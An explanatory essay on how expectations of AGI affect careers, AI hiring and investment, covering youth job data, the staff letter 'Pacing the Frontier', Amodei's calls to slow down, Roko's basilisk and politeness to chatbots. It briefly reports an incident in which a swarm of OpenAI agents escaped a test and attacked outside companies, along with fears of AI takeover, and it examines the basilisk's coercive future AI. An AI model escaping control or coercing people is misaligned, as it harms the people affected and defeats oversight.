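Sun interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, for about an hour each, and asked what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old from a random American state who gets Bs and rarely thinks about AI. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, she said that almost all of them, whatever their politics, told her they had no idea and that there wouldn't be many jobs left.

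Their answer is alarming as a sign of what insiders expect, but I would trust it less as a guide to the job market because, as Sun points out, most AI researchers have only worked in software. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages five recent estimates of how exposed occupations are to AI and finds physical work less exposed than investigative, artistic or entrepreneurial work. It also notes that high exposure doesn't necessarily reduce demand for workers, because cheaper work can attract more customers. These findings would help the 17-year-old only modestly, though more than the researchers' answer would.

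### What young people tell pollsters

Worry about AI and jobs is now common among young people. In the November 2025 Harvard Youth Poll of 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, more than said the same of immigration or outsourcing. Half of the 326 Harvard students who answered a survey by the undergraduate association and the AI safety club were worried about their prospects, though students who were already worried may have been more likely to respond.

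73% of people under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 points in two years, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in Newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*. In April 2026, 47% of recent graduates told the job site ZipRecruiter that AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to Slashdot's *Is AI Really to Blame for High Unemployment Among Recent Graduates?* (2026). Neither article gives the sample size, and graduates can't easily see why an employer turned them down. Someone could also agree with both statements and still expect an ordinary career.

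The *Wall Street Journal* and the research group NORC surveyed about 1,500 American adults in July 2025. Nearly 70% said that the American dream, the idea that hard work gets you ahead, no longer held true or never had. Only 25% thought they had a good chance of improving their standard of living, the lowest share since 1987. The respondents were of all ages, and their answers have many causes besides AI, such as housing prices.

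Students seem to be changing what they study. US enrollment in computer science fell in autumn 2025 after years of growth, and Newmoney describes rising interest in construction and plumbing. But a student could make that choice without believing in AGI. UA.News' *42% of recent US graduates work in jobs not requiring a degree* gives unemployment rates of 7.8% for recent graduates in computer engineering and 7% in computer science, compared with 2.1% in nursing.

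Polls like these can't show whether expecting AGI makes people study less, save less or feel worse. Researchers would have to ask about AGI directly and follow the same people for several years. Even then, a link between anxiety and belief in frightening forecasts wouldn't show which came first, because anxious people may find such forecasts easier to believe.

### The "Canaries" study

The most cited evidence that AI is already hurting young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms. The study includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that firms joining or leaving ADP don't distort the results. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

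They then divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings produced with GPT-4, and tracked the number of workers of each age in each group. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in each group in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were about 89 in the two most exposed groups by June 2026 and about 110 in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups.

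The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, and roughly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed group. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than firing more of them. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks to AI, as measured by how they use Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is more consistent with AI as a cause than with a general slump. Beginners often do routine work that employers can now give to AI, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

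Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the later fall in the most exposed jobs was also a return to normal after a pandemic boom. However, these jobs were back to their earlier position by November 2022, and they kept declining for more than three years.

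The ADP sample also leans toward large firms. For 2022 to 2024, a Census Bureau survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, compared with 13 in ADP's records. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar in the two sources, at 21 and 23 points. I would trust the finding for those industries but be much more cautious about extending it to the whole economy.

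### Remote work and other explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is that rising interest rates made firms cautious about hiring. Rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their result, and that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

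Remote work is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and consulting, are largely ones people can do from home. In separate models, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, relative to occupations with low exposure. When the same model included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

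They think this is because beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder at a distance. The timing supports their explanation. David Deming, a Harvard economist, writes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. He told NPR that the decline had begun about six months earlier, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

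Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work paper measures remote work only indirectly and AI use even less directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap in jobs that people can't do from home. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP payroll records, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. The two teams may disagree mainly because Brynjolfsson's team uses payrolls and Lambert and Schindler use online résumés.

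The cause matters to students choosing a career. If remote work reduced entry-level hiring, the jobs could return once firms learn to train beginners remotely or bring them back to the office. If AI reduced it, the jobs are likely to become scarcer as the models improve. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, before the most capable coding agents were in wide use.

### The summer of 2026

Many people expected the effects of AI to show up among the graduates of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it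 included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

This doesn't refute the Stanford study. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop manager counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but doesn't appear in the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues track. The household survey is also too small to support firm conclusions about narrow groups.

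Recent graduates have a harder time in the job market than they used to. Their unemployment rate was 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers. It exceeded the general rate in only eight months from 1990 to 2018, but has done so every month since January 2021, a reversal that began almost two years before ChatGPT. About 42% of recent graduates work in jobs that don't normally require a degree, slightly fewer than in October 2020. In the fall, employers planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

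Under30CEO's *Underemployment Hits Recent Grads* reports a Census Bureau finding that graduates in the fields most exposed to AI became five percentage points less likely to find a first job and earned about 13% less. In Britain, FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by the Economy* (2026) reports that unemployment 15 months after graduation rose from 6.2% to 6.8%. Fewer graduates went into coding, management consulting and graphic design, and more became nurses. The analysts blame the weak economy more than AI and found no evidence of widespread displacement.

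The data give a student reason to be nervous about becoming a junior programmer, but little reason to think that nothing she does will matter. They also don't show that leaving university would protect her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations that employ few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers as old as 30.

### Finishing a degree or leaving for a startup

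Suppose a student has two years of college left at $20,000 a year, and a startup offers her $80,000 a year to leave now. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American with a bachelor's degree earned about $80,000 in 2024, and the median worker who had started college but not finished earned about $53,000. Assume the startup closes after three years, she never goes back to college, and wages stay at those levels until AGI ends them.

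| | AGI ends wages in 3 years | AGI ends wages in 20 years | A full 45-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the degree | $40,000 | $1.40m | $3.40m |
| Leaves for the startup | $240,000 | $1.14m | $2.47m |
| Better choice | leaving, by $200,000 | finishing, by $259,000 | finishing, by $934,000 |

If only the first two futures are possible, leaving pays off on average when the chance of the 3-year timeline is above 259 / (259 + 200), or about 56%. If the alternative is a full career, the chance has to be above about 82%.

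Few forecasts justify that much confidence. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so its chance of arriving within three years must be lower. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A student who accepts the upper end of that range could defend leaving against a 20-year alternative. But the range is for what AI will be able to do, and her wages would end only once employers used it to replace her.

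The pay gap matters as much as the timeline. Part of the gap exists because people who finish college differ from people who don't, and AI could shrink the rest. If the gap were half as large, finishing would be only about $30,000 better over 20 years, and a 13% chance of the short timeline would be enough to justify leaving. Over a full career, she would still need to be about 65% sure of the short timeline. Shares in the startup could also make leaving the better choice, as they did for Anthropic's early staff, but most startups' shares end up worthless.

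The result changes if she can return to college. Suppose she works at the startup for three years, AGI doesn't arrive, and she then finishes her degree. After 20 years she has paid for the same two years of college and worked the same 18 years at $80,000, so she has the same $1.40 million as if she had stayed in college. A leave of absence therefore gives her most of the benefit of hurrying at little cost, provided the university keeps her place and she returns. Dropping out for good is much riskier, and so is staying enrolled without studying, because she pays tuition and may still not get the degree.

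## How personal races speed up AI development

A student who leaves university for an AI company because she expects AGI soon may make it arrive slightly sooner. If enough people act on this belief, the new staff and money let frontier AI companies build better models faster and so bring AGI closer. Forecasters see the progress and predict earlier dates, which leads more people to seek a position. Even a poorly founded forecast can come true partly because people acted on it, and an observer would have trouble telling it from a forecast that had been right all along.

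### An hour each

Suppose an engineer gains $1 million by joining a frontier AI company, and her work there brings AGI forward by one hour. If 10,000 people do the same, AGI arrives 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, earlier.

How much that matters depends on what people would have done with the time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment. He gives no figure. If, for illustration, each extra year lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, the engineer's hour would raise that chance by about one in 880,000, since a year has 8,760 hours. If she values her own life at $10 million, the added risk costs her about $11. Across the world's 8 billion people, it means about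 9,000 expected deaths.

| Risk that an extra year would remove | Cost to her of her own hour | Cost to her of all 10,000 hours | Expected deaths worldwide from her hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1 | $11,000 | 900 |
| 1 point | $11 | $114,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 points | $114 | $1.14m | 91,000 |

In every row she does better by taking the job, whatever the other 9,999 people do. In the last row, all of them would be better off if nobody had taken one, because each gains $1 million but bears a risk worth $1.14 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the other two rows the 10,000 gain as a group, and almost all the cost falls on people who never had such an offer, such as the nurse. The employees would therefore have a selfish reason to agree not to take the jobs only if an extra year removed about nine points of risk or more.

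The table leaves out the benefits of getting AGI sooner. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly 7,000 an hour. If AGI ended all those deaths at once, an hour's delay would lead to almost as many deaths as it prevents in the middle row. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Those cures would prevent far fewer than 7,000 deaths an hour, but some people would still die because of a delay.

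The feedback adds to the 14 months. If each month gained attracts enough people and money to gain another fifth of a month, the total is the first effect divided by (1 − 0.2), or about 17 months. If each month gained leads to another half a month, the total is about 27 months.

### Where the new people come from

Frontier AI companies have grown quickly, and many people in the industry work very long hours. Anthropic, for example, has more than five times as many employees as it had at the end of 2024. It is much less clear how much of this comes from fear of a deadline. Sun told Qureshi that researchers keep building AI for several reasons, including optimism, a belief that the technology is inevitable, and a wish to secure their own future before a permanent underclass forms, but she didn't estimate how common each reason is.

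Some of the newcomers to AI companies were university professors. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists AI company employees who signed an open letter in July. They include Boaz Barak of Harvard, now at OpenAI, and two Berkeley professors, Anca Dragan at Google and Dawn Song at Meta. Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* and both work at Thinking Machines Lab, also signed. The list doesn't show why anyone took their job, and academics had another reason to move, since few universities can afford the computing power for large experiments.

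Sun thinks culture also steers people away from safety work. "Doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, she says, and impressionable young people who might have worked on safety choose to build more capable models instead. She gives no numbers, and some people do choose safety work, including Blair and Kaufman, who left MIT and Harvard for safety organizations.

### Where the money comes from

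Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to the German report *Anthropic-IPO*. Its contractual commitments, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, total about $901 billion, with $71 billion due in the 12 months after September. The listing and a private share placement raised $107.3 billion. About $2 billion of that went to the seven founders, who sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Before fees, the rest would cover the $71 billion and leave about $34 billion.

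This money lets Anthropic train larger models sooner, but only some of the investors were betting on AGI. Chipmakers and cloud companies that supply Anthropic, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought the privately placed shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 30% of the offered shares will be held by the end of the year by index funds, which buy whatever is in an index regardless of their managers' views on AGI. Anthropic's roughly thirteenfold rise in revenue is also a good reason to invest, even for someone with no view about AGI.

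When a saver buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange, her money goes to the previous owner, not to Anthropic. Her purchase helps the company only by supporting the share price, which lets it raise more from each new share it sells and pay staff with fewer shares. The private savers who bet that AGI will arrive soon therefore speed up AI much less than the investors who bought new shares.

### Whether faster progress brings in more people

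In November, after METR reported a speedup at Anthropic, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier. But METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, which suggests that extra staff now explain less of the pace than they once did. Earlier recruits still contributed, because they built the tools that sped up the work.

It is harder to establish whether the new dates then persuade more people to change jobs. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as young founders telling Sun that 2026 was their last chance. Many applicants would want a job at Anthropic for the money even if they had never seen a forecast.

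### Rivals, replacements and chips

Much of the hiring that makes headlines only moves people between AI companies. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Shengjia Zhao went from OpenAI to Meta. These moves add no researchers to the industry and can slow it down while teams rebuild. But they also spread know-how, and the pay offers make AI more attractive to physicists and programmers who haven't joined the field yet.

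Refusing a job may also make little difference. If the engineer turns Anthropic down, the company hires the next applicant. That person may leave a vacancy at Google, which Google then fills, and so on until somebody from outside the industry takes the last open job. The number of people working on AI stays the same, and Anthropic loses only the difference in ability between her and the runner-up. This argument is convincing for jobs with many good applicants, but much less so for the few researchers whom Meta offered nine-figure packages, because a company with equally good substitutes wouldn't pay that much.

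A shortage of computing power may hold AI back more than a shortage of people does. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power that it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Customer demand may have caused the shortage, but researchers can't use chips that are serving customers. Data centers also need electricity, and new power plants and grid connections can take years to build.

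Suppose a company's pace follows a simple production function with an exponent of one quarter on researchers and three quarters on chips. Then 10% more researchers raise the pace by about 2.4%, and 10% more chips raise it by 7.4%. If chips and people are strong complements, extra researchers add even less. A counterargument is that a good researcher can get more out of the same chips, which is why companies pay so much for the best ones. The limit on what extra researchers add also doesn't apply to people who supply money, since the companies spend most of it on chips.

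Both objections reduce the hour by which one engineer brings AGI forward. If replacement cancels 90% of that hour and people account for only a quarter of the pace of AI progress, 90 seconds remain, and 10,000 people bring AGI forward by about ten days. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, each of them still causes about 230 expected deaths. That effect would have to be thousands of times smaller before a private gain of $1 million looked like a fair exchange.

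### The letter from the companies' own staff

People with a large stake in the race don't always want it to go faster. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, as did Amodei. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

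The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it called only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. The letter said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signers disagreed about how urgent this was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

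Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half the signatures, although many of them were months away from becoming millionaires. This suggests that money didn't decide their views, but they risked fairly little by signing. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A slowdown that applied to everybody might not hurt the value of the leaders' shares either, because it would also hold back the companies trying to catch them. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so some evidently saw a risk in giving their names.

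Jacob Coxon, another signer, gave up more by resigning from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation helped make worry about AI safety mainstream.

### Amodei's call to slow down, and what followed

Amodei published his own appeal in September, after Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for its listing. He called for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

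Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Musk said Amodei was right, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

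Trump refused to slow down, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Some critics read the essay as marketing for the listing. A call for caution could reassure customers and regulators, but Anthropic was also asking investors for $81 billion based on its growth. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it.

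The evaluators arrived, but with less access than Amodei had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says the companies are withholding some access to protect their intellectual property. In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommended similar steps across the industry.

Amodei went further on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to allow time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

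In the model above, a delay that pushed AGI back by the full six weeks, or 1,008 hours, would cancel the work of about 1,000 people who each brought it forward by an hour. The delay would have a smaller effect if OpenAI or Google reached the same point first. Outsiders also can't check what Anthropic's schedule would otherwise have been. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the shares were above their opening price the next day.

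Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His strategy is to lead the industry and persuade it to copy good safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in copying the practices. Zvi replies that by racing to the front, Anthropic also pushes other companies to race. He adds that candidates may praise a safety practice only because they think it will get them the job.

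Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and that limits how fast AI can improve itself. States had done most of the regulating so far, and he wants them to stay free to go further than any federal law.

### Why owners don't slow down alone

Suppose the engineer has $5 million of Anthropic shares and thinks the whole industry should slow down. Selling her shares would do almost nothing to slow it, because someone else would own them. If she persuaded Anthropic to slow down alone, customers might move to OpenAI. If the shares then fell 40%, she would lose $2 million, and AGI would arrive almost as soon. If every company slowed down and the shares fell 10%, she would lose $500,000, but AGI would arrive later. She could therefore reasonably vote for a law that binds every company and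 still oppose Anthropic slowing down alone.

Anthropic's financial commitments make it harder for the company to act alone. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If revenue stayed at that level, the $71 billion due within a year would leave about $10 billion for salaries and everything else. The IPO proceeds could cover a bad year, but the commitments continue for much longer. Anthropic does have more legal freedom than most companies because, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

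The companies can't simply agree to hold back their products either, because competition law may treat such an agreement between rivals as a cartel. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

An investor who owned every AI company would mind much less than an Anthropic shareholder if Anthropic lost customers to Google. Index funds come closest to owning them all, but they also own the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from the race, and they can't yet buy OpenAI. According to Axios, shares tied to AI make up about 40% of the US stock market and a record third of American wealth. An industry-wide slowdown could therefore reduce the pension of a nurse who never chose to buy AI shares, even if it also made her safer.

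## Trying to please a future superintelligence in advance

Some people think helping AI along could gain them both money and the favor of a superintelligence that may one day decide how everyone lives. The best-known argument of this kind is Roko's basilisk, named after the user who posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The argument is called a basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because it supposedly endangers anyone who hears it.

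In the popular version of Roko's basilisk, a future AI will punish everyone who knew it might exist and did nothing to help create it, so a sensible person should help now. Roko drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He was writing about donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which wanted a benevolent superintelligence to exist before a dangerous one did. The proposed AI would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

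Roko worried that such an AI might punish donors who had understood the danger but given less than all their spare income. A benevolent AI could prevent many of the deaths that happen every day, so a threat that made donors give more would save lives by bringing the AI sooner. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way.

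He also offered the donors a way out. On one interpretation of quantum physics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. A donor who bought a lottery ticket and resolved to give away any winnings would therefore give away a fortune in some branch. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that when a commenter asked Roko if he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

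### What has to be true

The popular version depends on six premises:

1. People build a superintelligence that can do what it likes with everyone.
2. It wants to have existed sooner, and is willing to punish people to bring that about.
3. It can tell who knew about it and failed to help, and can recreate those who have died.
4. People who expect to be dead by then care what happens to a copy of themselves.
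5. It carries out the threat even though doing so can no longer change anything.
6. People alive today can predict all this well enough for the threat to change what they do.

Short timelines simplify the argument, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 will probably be alive to meet it. She can ignore the fourth premise and the part about recreating the dead, but the argument still needs the other premises. After leaving LessWrong, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and mentioned a probability of around 1 in 500. All six premises would hold with that probability if each had about a 35% chance on average, given the ones before it.

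The fifth premise comes from a dispute about rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory, the standard view, recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But people who take both get $11,000 on average, while those who take only the second get $990,000.

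Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory. Its followers choose as if their choice also determined every accurate prediction of it, so they leave the $1,000 behind. Two followers who know enough about each other can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without communicating.

Roko applied the idea to threats. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Bob's program treats Alice well if she left him money and badly if she didn't. If she knows the program and is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay him. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't bother to punish her afterwards, and Alice could work that out in advance. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might punish her, because his decision and Alice's prediction of it depend on the same reasoning.

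### The deletion and what came of it

Yudkowsky replied with a furious comment, partly in capital letters, calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that superintelligences have a motive for blackmail only if people think about them in enough detail. Within about four hours he deleted the post and its discussion, saying it had psychologically harmed some readers. One person at the institute reportedly had nightmares about the idea. LessWrong banned the topic until October 2015.

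Many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's members believed in the basilisk. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that Roko's basilisk does not work, as far as he knew. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right. He had feared that somebody might find a version without the obvious flaws, and he saw no benefit in anyone reading about it. He also called removing the post a huge mistake. His original comment partly supports this account, since in it he advised people to ignore all such blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be vulnerable. But he had also written that Roko might have given superintelligences more reason to do evil, so the outsiders' conclusion was understandable.

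The ban gave the idea a much larger audience. A few months later, an anonymous editor described it on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the topic for years. Its editors mistook Roko's post for an appeal to support Yudkowsky's program, and LessWrong's members couldn't correct the mistake on their own site. Many counterarguments had been deleted along with the original discussions, so worried readers had nowhere to find them. Some wrote to RationalWiki for help.

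*Slate* covered the basilisk in 2014, and The Conversation credits it with bringing Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together. The popular version of the idea had replaced Roko's by the time of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which a programmer decides to work on an AI because "our digital overlords" will punish those who didn't help.

Few people seem to have been frightened for long. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers, 142 people (8.8%) said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worry about everything. The other 1,275 said they had not. People chose whether to take part, so the percentages are unreliable.

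### Why the threat is probably empty

The most common objection is that punishment would achieve nothing. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not, and punishing those who didn't would use resources without making the AI arrive any sooner.

Timeless decision theory weakens this objection, but Yudkowsky thinks a related one survives. An AI trying to influence people in the past would do best if they believed its threat and it then didn't carry it out. To be confident that it would follow through, a person would need very detailed knowledge of how it reasons. Yudkowsky says nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried.

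A person can also decide to ignore such threats, which removes the reason to make them. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on a closely related theory, an agent called Fiona receives a blackmail letter. She reasons that if she were the kind of agent that refuses, a blackmailer who could predict this would never have sent the letter. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that commits to refusing all future blackmail. The kind of theory that made the basilisk conceivable therefore also seems to recommend ignoring it, although nobody has proved this formally.

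This answer doesn't cover an AI that can't predict individuals and threatens everybody alike. Suppose it gains 10 units from each person who obeys and uses 1 unit to punish each person who doesn't. It comes out ahead if more than 1 person in 11 obeys. For a superintelligence with vast resources, each punishment might take only 0.01 units, and then 1 person in 1,000 would be enough. People who would never have given in could suffer because a few others did. However, the AI would have to follow through after everyone had made their choice. The sources that describe people as living in fear of the basilisk also don't name anybody who gave money or took a job because of it. Roko's lottery tickets may be the closest case.

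### The AI that punishes helpers

Even someone who accepts the decision theory has to decide which AI to please. In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would give up something finite for a possible infinite reward. The usual reply is that there might be many gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to the basilisk in the original discussion, and Roko accepted it in 2020.

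Suppose the engineer is considering giving $100,000 to speed up AI, and that the punishment would be as bad for her as losing $1 billion. If there is a 1 in 500 chance of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and no other AI punishes anyone, refusing costs her $2 million on average, so she should give the money. The table adds a second possible AI, which punishes people who did help.

| Chance of an AI that punishes non-helpers | Chance of an AI that punishes helpers | Average cost of helping | Average cost of not helping |
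|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | none | $0.10m | $2.00m |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 600 | $1.77m | $2.00m |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | $2.10m | $2.00m |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 | $2.60m | $2.00m |

Helping stops being worthwhile once the chance of the second AI rises above about 1 in 526. To justify helping, she would have to know that the chance was lower than that, but nobody can say whether the chance of either AI is nearer to 1 in 500 or 1 in a trillion. A worse punishment doesn't strengthen the argument. If it were as bad as losing $1 trillion, a difference of 1 in 10 million between the two chances would decide whether helping was worthwhile.

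An AI that punishes the people who helped create it is no more far-fetched than the basilisk, which holds people responsible for deaths that an earlier AI would have prevented. An engineer who brings AGI forward, even by an hour, may also cause deaths if people would have used that time to make AI safer. A benevolent AI that assigned responsibility in this way might blame her more than it blamed a nurse who never thought about AI.

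The best defense of the basilisk is that the two chances may not be equal, because people build AI and could build one that favors their supporters. In a 2019 comment on LessWrong's article, a reader who signed as TomR made a stronger argument that doesn't depend on punishing the past. He argued that any AI that takes power will probably have living opponents, and punishing them would help protect it. Human rulers do the same, as happened to Khodorkovsky when he funded opposition parties.

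This is a good reason to be careful about opposing an existing power, but a much weaker reason to serve a future one. A new ruler cares mostly about what people can do for or against it now. Berezovsky helped Putin rise to power and still ended up in exile.

### Saying "please" to chatbots

A milder form of the same thought is common, at least as a joke. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 Americans and 518 Britons, about half of whom used AI. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT* reports that 67% of the American users and 71% of the British users were polite to AI, and that 12% of respondents were polite in case of a robot uprising. TRT World's *Saying ‘Thank you’ to ChatGPT burns through millions* puts that last figure at 18%. Both figures can be right, because 18% of the 67% who are polite is about 12% of all users. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to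 AI assistants* describes the 12% as a drop from 18% in an earlier poll, which looks like a misunderstanding.

The 18% probably represents about 30 Americans, since roughly 260 of the 510 used AI and about 174 of those were polite to it. Nobody knows how many were joking. The other 82% of polite Americans said they were just being courteous. A vaguer belief was more common in a Talker Research survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 39% thought that our past behavior toward AI would one day be taken into account somehow.

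In April 2025 an X user wondered how much OpenAI had spent on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman replied, "Tens of millions of dollars well spent—you never know." Entrepreneur reported this as confirmation of the cost, while Quartz noted the reply's cheeky tone. Altman gave no calculation, so the figure was probably part of the joke.

Courtesy might even save business customers money. Providers charge them by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts each led to more than 14 extra tokens, which together cost $0.000168. If every prompt were impolite rather than polite, the provider would earn about $369,000 more a day, or $135 million a year. Unlike a "please" inside a request, though, a separate "thank you" makes the model write another reply,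 which uses more tokens.

### Whether politeness gets better answers

Some people are polite to AI because they think it gets them better answers. Kurtis Beavers, a design manager at Microsoft, says that proper etiquette "helps generate respectful, collaborative outputs", according to 10 Play's *OpenAI CEO Says Users Saying 'Please & Thank You' Costs It Millions*. His claim is about tone, but experiments on accuracy have found small effects in different directions.

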